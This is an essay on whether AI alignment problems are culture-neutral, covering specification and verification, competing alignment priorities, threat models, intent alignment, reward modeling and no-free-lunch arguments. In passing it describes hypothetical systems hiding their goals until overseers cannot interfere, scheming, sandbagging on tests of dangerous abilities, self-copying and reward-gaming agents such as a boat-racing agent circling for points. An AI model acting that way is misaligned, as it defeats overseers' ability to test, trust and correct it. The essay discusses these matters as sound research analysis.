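# Whether Technical Alignment Problems Are Culture-Neutral

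## The claim of neutrality and the terms needed to test it

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence system behave, or pursue goals, as a person or group intends or a written standard specifies. Companies, universities and government institutes in many countries do this work, much of it on large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to generate new text. Much of the work looks like ordinary engineering, in which researchers train a system, try to break it, study its internal workings and measure how often it goes wrong. But someone has to decide what behaviour is intended, and people in different societies intend different things. Some researchers think the engineering comes out the same whoever does it, while others think values and cultural habits affect every part of it. They disagree partly about the word "neutral", which covers several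 claims that need separate evidence.

### The two positions

The case for neutrality is strongest when it starts from what engineers cannot yet do. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that people disagree enormously about right and wrong, religion and policy. But they call the question of whose values to load into a very powerful AI moot, because nobody can get any particular goal into one. (The philosopher Iason Gabriel describes a similar view, which he calls the "simple thesis", that we can solve the technical problem first and load the values later.) Yudkowsky and Soares add that most people, whatever else divides them, do not want all life on Earth destroyed. That is a value judgment, but it hardly varies between cultures, so a judgment can be both value-laden and culture-neutral.

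*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes a cleaning robot whose designers check only for visible dirt because a full inspection takes time. A robot that learns from that check may well learn to push the dust under the rug. Teams in Lagos and Oslo would both find the dust there and know, without consulting their traditions, that something had gone wrong.

Against this, Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, argues from anthropology that what appears to be a technical problem is "irreducibly cultural and social". This objection goes further than the familiar complaint that engineers put Western values into their machines. On this view, alignment methods already assume that values can be inferred from behaviour, expressed as quantities and maximised. Many traditions do not share this theory of what values are. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example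 of the wink shows why inferring values from behaviour is difficult. The same contraction of an eyelid can be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and nobody can tell which from a record of eyelid movements.

Schmer-Galunder's everyday example is the image generator in Google's Gemini, which the company suspended in February 2024 after users found it drawing racially diverse Nazi soldiers and female popes. Google had been trying to correct a real fault, the tendency of such systems to draw white men by default, and had added a hidden instruction to diversify the people in every picture. The example is a good one, but it supports both sides of the neutrality question. A blanket instruction that ignores context will go wrong whichever company writes it, and Google treated the soldiers as a mistake. But measurement cannot settle what sort of face a generator should draw when someone asks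 for "a doctor" without giving a country or century.

The Gemini case is also evidence against the argument that the choice of values is moot, because the generator followed Google's instruction too well. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about the goals of machines far more capable than people, but most current work has a more modest aim. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from the Singapore AI Safety Institute with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, scientists largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, and so alignment research in practice concerns behaviour. Developers publish documents that set out the behaviour they want, and they get enough of it, though imperfectly, for the choice of document to matter.

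Yudkowsky and Soares accept that choosing values is a thorny problem, but one they would love to be facing. Schmer-Galunder grants that optimization works well where "better" is unambiguous, as with a shorter route or a lower error rate. They disagree about how much of alignment has such an unambiguous standard.

### Alignment and three of its problems

Alignment needs a target, the standard that a system ought to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. The question "is it aligned?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whose intentions, values or norms are meant.

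Goal misgeneralization is a training failure. The system learns a goal that fits everything it met in training and then, in new conditions, competently pursues that goal although it is not the one its designers intended. Suppose the cleaning robot learned its trade only in houses with pale floors, where every dark patch was dirt: in a house with a dark rug it may scrub the rug bald, and do so with great skill. (The visible-dirt check is a different fault, goal misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing from the start.)

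Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output. The word also refers to research that seeks this understanding, which is called "mechanistic" when it traces the causal steps inside the network. With the robot, researchers would look for the internal signal that sets off the scrubbing and test whether it tracks dirt or only darkness.

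A robust system keeps behaving as intended under a wide range of conditions, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. The robot is robust if it copes with both a flickering lamp and brown tape that a child has stuck to the floor to confuse it.

Two of these problems presuppose an intention, because nobody can say that a system has learned the wrong goal or stopped behaving as it should without some view of the right goal and the proper behaviour. Interpretability seems at first not to need one, since the facts about a network don't depend on what anyone wanted from it.

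### Four meanings of "culture-neutral"

Something is culture-neutral if its content and verdict stay the same when people with other cultural backgrounds and values do the work. For alignment, that could mean any of four things:

1. The failure occurs whoever builds the system.
2. A method works whoever uses it.
3. Everyone would call the same result a success.
4. Everyone would choose the same problem to study.

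An argument for one of these is not by itself an argument for any other. For example, Gabriel and Ghazavi describe how researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding its score. The agent kept circling, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. Anyone who repeats the set-up, in any country, should expect similar behaviour. But whether that behaviour is a failure depends on the target. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race, whereas a player who cared about points would be happy with the result.

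The claim that these failures recur is also disputed. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces failures to basic design choices, to the data and computing power that systems require, and to developers' decisions about how to deliver them. If that is right, builders who chose differently might never meet some of these failures. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats failures as independent of builders' choices. It is weaker where every builder makes the same choice, and few have found a way to avoid rewarding a system on a proxy for what they really want.

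The same method can work for people who disagree about what counts as success. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that techniques developed to prevent harmful output also serve censorship and manipulation. A censor who trains a model to avoid a forbidden subject may use the same procedure as a company that trains it to withhold instructions for making nerve gas. The procedure may work equally well for both, though each could regard the other's result as a disaster. Whether it succeeded therefore depends on who is judging, which LaCroix (2026) makes explicit in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* by asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

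A method can also work better in some languages than in others, even when people agree on the result they want. Almost everyone would like to keep models from learning how to make biological weapons, and one way to do so is to filter the relevant text out of their training data. The Singapore agenda warns that such filtering has to handle the internet's many languages. A filter might catch the dangerous passages in English but miss them in Tamil.

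People who agree about failures, methods and results may still fund different problems. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that major shifts in what machine learning researchers work on are not and cannot be "objective" processes. Its case study is the rise of deep learning (the training of many-layered networks).

### Where values enter a science

Philosophers had argued about the neutrality of science for decades before anyone trained a neural network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity*, following a 1917 essay by the sociologist Max Weber, lists four stages at which values may affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis based on that evidence, and spreading and applying the results.

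Only some values are thought to be a threat. Cognitive values, such as predictive accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power, are reasons for thinking a theory true, or at least for preferring it as a theory. Someone who fits a curve to scattered data must use judgment to balance accuracy against simplicity, but most philosophers regard that judgment as benign. Contextual values are moral, personal, social, political and cultural values, such as justice, pleasure or the conservation of nature. The value-free ideal is the principle that scientists should minimize the influence of contextual values on their reasoning when they gather evidence and when they accept or reject hypotheses. Cases in which people violated the ideal show its appeal. Officials in Nazi Germany condemned the theory of relativity because its inventors were Jewish, and the Soviet state imprisoned the biologist Nikolai Vavilov,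 who died in prison, because his genetics did not fit Marxist-Leninist doctrine.

Most philosophers disagree only about the role of values in gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. Nearly all of them, including defenders of the value-free ideal, accept that interests and values influence which problems scientists choose and what people do with the answers. So the fact that Californian companies study the problems that worry them does not refute the ideal. Gabriel and Ghazavi's claim that no technology of scale is value neutral does not refute it either, because they mean that any such technology makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely, which is a claim about application. However, anyone who claims that everyone would choose the same alignment problems is claiming more than the defenders of value-free physics do.

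A further question is whether scientists can live up to the ideal, even in the two disputed stages. Evidence about people often already contains judgments. Schmer-Galunder cites Kate Crawford's examination of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures that underlies much of modern computer vision. Crawford found a photograph of a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic, boozer, soaker, souse". A system that reproduces this label is scored as accurate. Other objections are more general. The philosopher Helen Longino denies that the cognitive values are purely cognitive, since a preference for simplicity over variety, for instance, can be political. Hilary Putnam drew attention to "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. "Dangerous technology" is one, and "harmful output" seems to be another. A third objection comes from inductive risk, the chance of wrongly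 accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, because how large a chance is tolerable depends on how bad the error would be.

### Specification, validation and verification

Weber's four stages leave out deciding how the object of study ought to behave, which alignment researchers cannot avoid. Unlike a physicist studying electrons, the builder of an AI system makes this decision and then investigates whether the system behaves as intended. Engineers have long had words for these tasks, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's Consensus adopts them. Specification defines the desired behaviour. Validation makes sure that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). Verification gives justifications or guarantees, in words or in numbers, that the system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?").

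The cleaning robot's specification might require that no loose particle wider than a millimetre remain on the floor by six o'clock. Someone can verify this by inspecting the floor at six. But if the family leaves grains of rice on the floor before a small shrine, the robot will remove them and pass its inspection, even though it has seriously wronged the family. The fault is in the specification, and it should have been found during validation.

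The neutrality claim applies most naturally to verification, because verification compares a system's conduct with a stated standard, and a person can make that comparison without endorsing the standard. A teetotaller can check whether a bottle of spirits contains 40 per cent alcohol. Values enter earlier, when somebody writes the specification, but people who would have written a different one can still agree on whether the system meets this one. The Consensus divides its material in much the same way. It places robustness testing and interpretability under verification, while under specification and validation it describes human disagreement about how AI should behave as a "fundamentally unsolvable" problem.

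How much neutrality this provides depends on how the specification is worded. An inspector has little to decide if it says "no particle wider than a millimetre", but a great deal if it says "leave the room respectable" or tells a chatbot not to produce harmful text. When a specification contains a thick concept such as "respectable" or "harmful", the inspector has to supply some of the judgment it left out, and two inspectors from different places may supply it differently.

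In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that the best explanation of a network depends on what the interpreter wants to do with it. A rough account may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more detailed one. They conclude that explanations are value-laden, which is surely right in their sense of the term. But purpose is distinct from culture, so an engineer in Osaka and an engineer in Ohio who both need the guarantee have the same reason to ask for the more detailed account. If they want different things from the model, they have reason to ask for different accounts, and the cultural question is then whether their backgrounds explain why they want different things.

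## Deciding what counts as an alignment problem

Even before researchers train a model, what they want from it influences which failures they regard as alignment problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, start from the observation that "aligned" describes a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to specify what they are aligning and to what. They find three answers in the machine learning literature and argue that researchers cannot always pursue all three at once.

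### Three answers, or six

The first answer is that alignment means task reliability, so a system is aligned if it does what its developers or users want. The test is whether its measurable behaviour on a particular task matches the developer's intention. OpenAI used "aligned" this way when it introduced InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, and described models that wrote untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text as "not aligned with their users".

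Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. The assessment covers the system together with the people and institutions around it, and the standard comes from outside the company. A recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers wanted, succeeds at task reliability but fails at social judiciousness if it also leaves its users addicted or polarized.

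Takeover avoidance concerns future systems more capable than people. Such a system is misaligned if it optimizes for an undesirable state of the world. A system cleverer than its overseers would have a reason to hide its goal until nobody could interfere, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of alignment. Researchers with this concern study stand-ins for that goal, such as the apparent goals or preferences of present models.

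Jha had earlier helped to draw finer distinctions. Grietzer and Jha (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, listed six problems, each of which somebody calls "the alignment problem":

1. preventing a takeover by AI agents that come to optimize for ends of their own
2. making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people
3. getting AI to solve problems as its user or designer specified them
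4. protecting and enhancing human agency
5. getting advanced agents to learn a human utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much people value them)
6. steering AI towards good systemic and long-term outcomes

Anyone who puts one of these at the centre relies on a theory of how the six are related and which is hardest, and usually leaves the theory unstated. Grietzer and Jha's main example is what they call the Berkeley model, after work at the University of California in the late 2010s, which reduces the whole list to the fifth problem. On that view an advanced agent has either learned human values or is motivated to take over, so value learning would take care of everything else. They reply that value learning may not be necessary, since people treat their friends well without fully knowing what those friends care about. It may not be sufficient either, because a system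 can understand human values without caring about them. (They also doubt that the technical work is indifferent to which values one chooses, which is a separate argument.)

The list is imprecise. In a comment, Jha called the distinctions "very rough attempts" to mark out research tastes. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that people rarely use "alignment" for the first problem, which already has a name, "the control problem". But according to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on exactly that problem, and others borrowed it later. The reader also suggested giving each problem a more specific name, and so accepts that there are several.

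Many researchers don't say which alignment target they mean. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment in language technology. Annotators recorded each paper's target from its title and abstract, and the label they used most often was "underspecified". Some of those papers may name a target in the main text. But a team that never names its target still has one, which may just be whatever the available ratings of people's preferences reward.

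### How a threat model picks the failure

A threat model is an account of where harm would come from, specific enough to suggest what might prevent it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński distinguish harms that occur because a system lacks a skill from harms that occur because it uses a skill toward the wrong end. Their main example is the tendency of language models to "hallucinate", or confidently state falsehoods.

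Suppose a company finds a way to make its chatbot state fewer falsehoods. If alignment means task reliability, this is clear progress, because users wanted true answers. People who worry about chatbots spreading misinformation will welcome it too. But a researcher who fears takeover may see it as a step backwards unless specific countermeasures come with it. A model with a more accurate picture of the world may also have a more accurate picture of its own situation, including when people are testing it. It could use this knowledge to scheme against its overseers or to sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

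The example shows only that a conflict is possible. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński themselves list as an open question how often work that reduces hallucination also increases the capabilities a scheming model would need. The answer would not depend on which camp ran the experiment, and if it is "hardly ever", both camps could support the same work.

A second source of conflict is the difference between checking for good behaviour and checking for bad. The rule "everything the system does is something we want" is logically equivalent to "the system does nothing we don't want". In practice, though, testers check the first on a fixed task, such as a set of mathematics problems, and nobody can list all the unwanted acts that the second rules out. A developer can therefore raise a model's mathematics score and find that the model also makes more things up. Something like this happened in 2025 with OpenAI's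 o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than GPT-4.5.

Researchers who share the same politics and care equally about the same people can still disagree about what to fix, because they have different threat models. Researchers found in 2018 that commercial face classifiers, including IBM's, were racially biased. If the harm comes from unrepresentative training data, the remedy is more photographs of dark-skinned people. But IBM had also tested facial recognition with the New York police, and someone who fears what the police will do with the tool may not want it to work better on dark-skinned faces.

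Some threat models are also written into company policy. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that state which capabilities oblige them to act. Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?* that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. An employee who builds tests for a typical framework will therefore measure the first group of harms and leave out discrimination, whatever their views on racism.

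### Two research communities

People who work on AI takeover and people who work on discrimination mostly belong to different communities, known as AI safety and AI ethics. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński cite *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) as evidence that each group cites its own members, but that paper measured co-authorship, not citations. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword and found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors in the same field. Five steps along the network connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random, so the separation is real but modest by this measure. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields, which suggests that the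 fields are not closed to each other. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) rejects the division into two camps altogether.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers and finds that 75% of those in ethics and 60% of those in safety never refer to the other field. Papers that engage closely with the other field tend to do so over whose values a system should serve. None of the 59 papers classed as bridging the two fields dealt with robustness against attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. Robustness engineers and ethicists may have little to disagree about on this topic, or they may never have discussed it.

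Safety and ethics researchers study some of the same phenomena. When a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers look at how far its performance falls, while ethics researchers look at whether the drop is unfair to some groups, though one experiment could measure both.

Silva and Oduro report a starker contrast in what the fields study. By their count, direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. However, some of this gap comes from how they sorted the papers. They had a language model put each paper in exactly one class, using definitions that counted research on discrimination as ethics and research on misuse and catastrophic risk as safety, so a paper mainly about discrimination was unlikely to be classed as safety. Their figures on growth are more informative. Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020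 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics, so the field's attention has shifted towards one set of problems.

These differences are between disciplines. None of the counts compares countries, so they don't show whether Chinese and Western researchers, for example, choose the same problems. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński also observe that the separation of two communities doesn't show whether their aims conflict.

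### Whether a disagreement about facts is cultural

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński argue that the dispute is partly about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so they infer that researchers who put another ideal first must think takeover implausible. But someone might think takeover quite likely and still work on discrimination, because people suffer from it now or because there seems to be no useful research to do on takeover. Judgments about which problems matter most also influence people who focus on extinction. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and replied that once everyone is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter".

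Still, much of the dispute seems to be factual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk into separate premises, then looked for where optimists and pessimists diverge. On existential risk, about 40% of the root disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and 11% values. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. However, podcast guests are a narrow group, and a value they all share would not appear as a disagreement even if many other people rejected it.

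Koçak and colleagues also make no claim about why the speakers hold their beliefs, which culture could influence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Many of the experts did not know specific AI safety concepts. Some of the difference may therefore come from what people have read, which depends on where they trained and whom they talk to.

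People with identical values may choose different alignment problems because their backgrounds lead them to expect different risks. The choice of problem is therefore not culture-neutral, although each problem remains the same for whoever takes it up. A researcher's background may explain why they expect an AI takeover, but it doesn't make takeover any more or less likely. Similarly, a village that remembers a flood may build a levee while another on the same river, with no such memory, builds a school, but their histories don't affect how high the water will rise next spring. Evidence can narrow this kind of disagreement. A river gauge would help the villages agree about the risk of floods, but not about whether a school matters more than flood protection.

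The comparison is slightly too simple, because people also differ in how much evidence they demand. Some researchers dismiss AI takeover as speculation, while others accept that studying systems that do not yet exist requires speculation. How much doubt to tolerate before acting is a question of inductive risk, so a dispute that looks wholly factual can contain a value judgment.

### Whether the priorities really compete

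A moderate critic can grant all this and reply that the three ideals seldom conflict in practice, so work on one is generally good enough for the others. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński take this objection more seriously than the claim that alignment is a single ideal. They agree that filtering training data may serve both takeover avoidance and social judiciousness without much loss of task reliability, and that outside evaluation of models may be valuable from several points of view. But "evaluation" covers very different tests, so an official worried about demographic bias might commission an audit and receive a report on whether the model can copy itself to other computers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński conclude that anyone who claims broad harmony between the ideals needs a positive argument, and say they have not found one in the literature.

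That is fair, but both sides bear a burden of proof. In the audit example, two concerns compete for one budget, which is a milder conflict than one where progress on the first sets back the second. For the stronger kind, they rely mainly on hallucination, where no one has yet made the measurements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a better documented case, in which methods for reducing toxic speech biased models against marginalized groups. But toxicity and bias both fall under social judiciousness, so the conflict is within one ideal.

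Different values can also lead to the same technical choice. In *Foundational values for foundation models*, Baxter and Germani (2026) examine why researchers in medical imaging use or avoid foundation models, which are large pretrained systems that others adapt to new tasks. Researchers who value speed and low memory use have a reason to build their own small model. Those who value novelty also have a reason to build their own, though it will probably be larger. A technical choice is therefore a poor guide to the values behind it.

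### From the choice of a problem to its content

In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a method of finding a ship's longitude. Its motives were naval and commercial, and a country without a fleet might have spent the money on something else. But a ship's longitude is the same for a British captain and a Chinese one, so choosing a problem for value-laden reasons is not enough to make its content value-laden.

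Some alignment problems are unlike longitude because of how researchers define them. The three conceptions all use evaluative words, requiring that a system do what we "want" or avoid "undesirable" trends or effects. Somebody would have to say what is undesirable before anyone could look for it, even if every researcher had chosen the same problem. Narrower questions can avoid such words, such as whether a particular training method lowers the rate of false statements on a fixed set of questions, and whether it also makes a model better at recognizing tests.

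The influence of selection may extend further. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Ravit Dotan and Smitha Milli argue that researchers who commit to one type of model also change what counts as a better result. For example, model A might do better than model B when data are scarce but worse when data are plentiful. Deep learning resembles B, and as it became more popular, researchers increasingly compared models in settings with plenty of data and computing power. These comparisons favour B and the organizations that own the data.

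This is a serious point about whether A or B wins, but anyone who compares them at both sizes will find A ahead at one and B ahead at the other, whichever they hoped would win. Similarly, in the hallucination case, if a laboratory reported both the rate of false statements and the model's skill at recognizing tests, a researcher worried about misinformation and one worried about takeover could accept both figures and still disagree about whether to release the model.

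## Whether values drop out once a target is fixed

Two teams that have chosen different targets might still collect data, train and test in the same way. Much of the field works as if this were true. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe values, and 91% name no particular group whose values a system should follow. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works, mostly on training from human feedback, so it may not represent the rest of the field. These omissions do little harm if one method serves every target equally well, but otherwise readers need to know the target before they can judge the method.

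### The case for separation

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, proposed a definition that separates the technical problem from the question of values. A system is aligned if it is trying to do what you want it to do, which he called "intent alignment" on the podcast AXRP (2021). The definition concerns motive and leaves out knowledge and skill. An assistant that buys you apples because it believes you like them is aligned, even if you prefer oranges. The definition also doesn't specify what you should want, so a missionary and an atheist could each have an aligned assistant. But some philosophy remains, because Christiano counts working out the meaning of "what you want" as part of the alignment problem.

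The orthogonality thesis is about which goals could fill that blank. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its final goal. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally and defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use.

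The thesis gives less support to separation than it seems to. Bostrom notes that it concerns logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a machine a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He thinks a machine that counts sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Armstrong expects human goals to be the easiest to build in, because people understand them best. They disagree about which goals are easy, but both expect the difficulty to depend on the goal.

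*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of organisms, but Bostrom contrasts artificial minds with evolved ones for that reason. The objection could still apply to language models, which learn from text that evolved creatures wrote. It would then concern which goals training tends to produce, and other combinations of goal and intelligence would remain possible.

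Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make the claim about a specific training method. A user judges an agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns to predict those judgments. The agent then learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, a process called reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues set aside what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences the agent should serve, how to combine the preferences of several users, and when it should disobey. They claim that their approach does not depend on a particular moral theory, set of laws, social custom or user preference, as long as people can give enough feedback. They add in parentheses that the payload might affect how much feedback is needed.

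Leike and colleagues also give a short existence proof. Let H be the set of histories (complete records of what the agent did and observed) in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, some reward function makes the best policy one that stays inside H. An obvious candidate gives a positive reward for histories in H and zero for any other. The argument works whatever H contains, so groups with very different values could use it. But it takes H as given. Leike and colleagues state as a separate assumption that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback.

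*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) contains a similar statement about systems more capable than people. Its experiments train strong models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for human supervision of such systems. An appendix lists the assumptions behind the plan, including "No need to solve human values", meaning that researchers can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid "egregiously catastrophic outcomes" before they answer hard philosophical questions about values. The appendix adds that these assumptions are not necessarily valid, so it is a misreading to cite the line as a finding.

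### The case against

Gabriel gave the simple thesis its name, but he doubts that the choice of values can be left until the technical work is done. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), he argues that the methods used to build agents may influence which values anyone can encode in them. For instance, reinforcement learning maximizes a total, so it seems a better fit for moral theories that also maximize something than for theories of rights. He concludes that people who want a technology open to many values may have to deliberately design it that way.

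Gabriel argues that a designer who has a system learn values from people still has to make choices about values. If the system learns from a moral expert, somebody has to pick the expert. If it learns from a large record of human behaviour, somebody has to decide whether to include the behaviour of cruel people. Even then, a record of what people do does not establish what they ought to do.

This argument refutes the view that learning from examples removes the need to choose values. But the simple thesis holds only that the choice can come later, and picking the examples may just be how one loads the values. A defender can therefore treat all of Gabriel's questions as questions about the target. His point about methods is harder to reconcile with the thesis, because it implies that some values will load less well than others.

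Grietzer and Jha make a similar point in criticizing "content indifference", the assumption that the technical problem of aligning a system to a goal is fully separable from the problem of choosing the goal. They apply to training methods the programming term "type-signature", which specifies what kind of input a function takes. A goal that is awkward to express for one training method may be easy to express for another. They grant that researchers might discover a fully generic method, perhaps one that reads goals from the brain, and claim only that the alternative is equally plausible. They report no experiment, so their argument shows that the assumption needs evidence but does not show that it is false.

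### Three claims under one name

These disputes are easier to judge if one treats an alignment method as a function. The method M takes a target T and data D about that target, and returns a system, M(T, D). People then measure how often the system fails by T's own standard. Let n(T, ε) be the smallest amount of data that brings the failure rate below some tolerable level ε. Separation could then mean any of these:

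1. M is defined for every target. Whatever T is, somebody can put it into the required form and run the procedure.
2. M works for every target. For each T and each ε above zero, n(T, ε) is finite.
3. M works equally well and cheaply for every target. For a given ε, n(T, ε) is the same for all T.

The last of these can be called parity. Colour film was defined for every face, since it could photograph anyone, but for years it lacked parity. Kodak balanced it using reference photographs of white women, and darker faces came out badly.

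The existence proof in Leike and colleagues shows that a suitable reward exists for every achievable target. They also call their method agnostic, meaning that it works for every target given enough feedback, but they give up parity between targets by conceding in a parenthesis that some may need more feedback than others. Gabriel, Grietzer and Jha mainly attack parity, so the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions whether the method is even defined for every target, since a method that learns a reward can't learn a target that no reward can represent.

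### Three targets worked through

Suppose an assistant books appointments at a small clinic, and its target is to follow the staff's instructions. The data are instructions paired with attempts to carry them out, and the staff mark which attempts did what they asked. To test the assistant, they give it new instructions and count the failures. A receptionist who asked for a Tuesday appointment can see in seconds whether the assistant booked one.

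If the target is to maximize average welfare, the clinic needs to know how its patients' lives go over months, including the lives of people who gave up waiting. Nobody can observe welfare directly, so the clinic has to choose a measure that makes one patient's relief from pain comparable with another's return to work. It also needs a controlled trial to test whether its schedule produces higher average welfare than other schedules would. Somebody must also decide whether the average covers the patients or the whole town.

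If the target is never to break a promise, the assistant needs examples of what counts as a promise. "I'll try to fit you in" may be a commitment in one place and a polite refusal in another. It also needs examples of people releasing it from its word, and of cases where breaking a promise would do some good. Testing is difficult because the target says "never". If the assistant keeps its word in 3,000 independent trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that it breaks fewer than about one promise in 1,000 under those conditions, but cannot conclude that it breaks none. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that finite observations cannot in general certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs. (The test must also check that the assistant still makes promises, since one that never made any would pass.)

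A reward-based method is at least roughly defined for all three targets, since the clinic can reward approval, reward measured welfare or penalize every breach. But the data and tests are much harder to produce for some targets than for others, which gives some content to Grietzer and Jha's "type-signatures". People can judge instruction-following one action at a time, but to judge welfare they must look at a whole population, and to judge promise-keeping they must look at the assistant's whole history. None of these targets belongs to one culture. People everywhere care about welfare and promises, though they differ over how much weight each deserves and what excuses a breach. The difference in difficulty is therefore a failure of parity, but not yet a cultural one.

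Other obstacles are the same for everyone. Großmann reports that deciding whether a neural network satisfies an alignment property over all its inputs is computationally intractable in the worst case. This holds for any property that some systems have and others lack, which includes every target worth having. He presents the result as a reason to think alignment is unsolvable in general, but grants that narrow objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The result counts against neither side here because it applies equally to all these targets.

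He raises a more awkward problem for treating a method as a function. A widely used system may change the values by which people later judge it, for example by making them more accepting of machines that act on their own. T then depends partly on M(T, D). A team can fix the target as of some date or update it as people's values change. This choice is another value judgment about the target, and only a fixed target lets the team treat T as an input that its own system cannot alter.

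### Every conceivable target

Parity provably fails if "every target" means every conceivable one. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, a general result about machine learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. A learning program sees whether six of them are tasty and has to predict the other two, which can turn out in four ways. Whatever the program predicts, it will get both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Every program therefore has an average error of one half over the four cases.

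The same argument applies if the bowls become eight kinds of request to the clinic's assistant and "tasty" becomes "acceptable". Four societies agree about six kinds of request and differ about the other two. A method given only the six shared verdicts produces the same system for all four societies. That system satisfies one society on both remaining kinds, fails another on both, and gets one of the two right for each of the others. To distinguish the societies, the method would need verdicts on the missing cases or some other information about them. Open-ended use always includes cases that nobody has judged, so the claim that the method works for every conceivable target also fails there.

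*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a more general formula. A learning algorithm's performance depends on an inner product of two lists, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Each list has an entry for every possible target function. One holds the weight the algorithm gives to each function, and the other holds the function's probability in the real world, given the training data. An algorithm therefore generalizes well when it puts its weight on functions that are in fact probable.

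Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, which some people draw from the theorem, that all algorithms are equally good. That conclusion depends on treating every possible situation as equally likely, which in effect assumes that learning is impossible. They accept the more modest conclusion that any program learning from data alone must have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to extend what it has seen in some ways and not others. They add that many standard algorithms also take an explicit set of hypotheses as input, and can be justified relative to that set.

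A defender of separation can therefore reasonably reply that the procedure can be the same for everyone, while each team supplies a bias suited to its target. But this works only if teams can choose their bias, and a team that adapts a large language model inherits much of its bias from whoever trained it.

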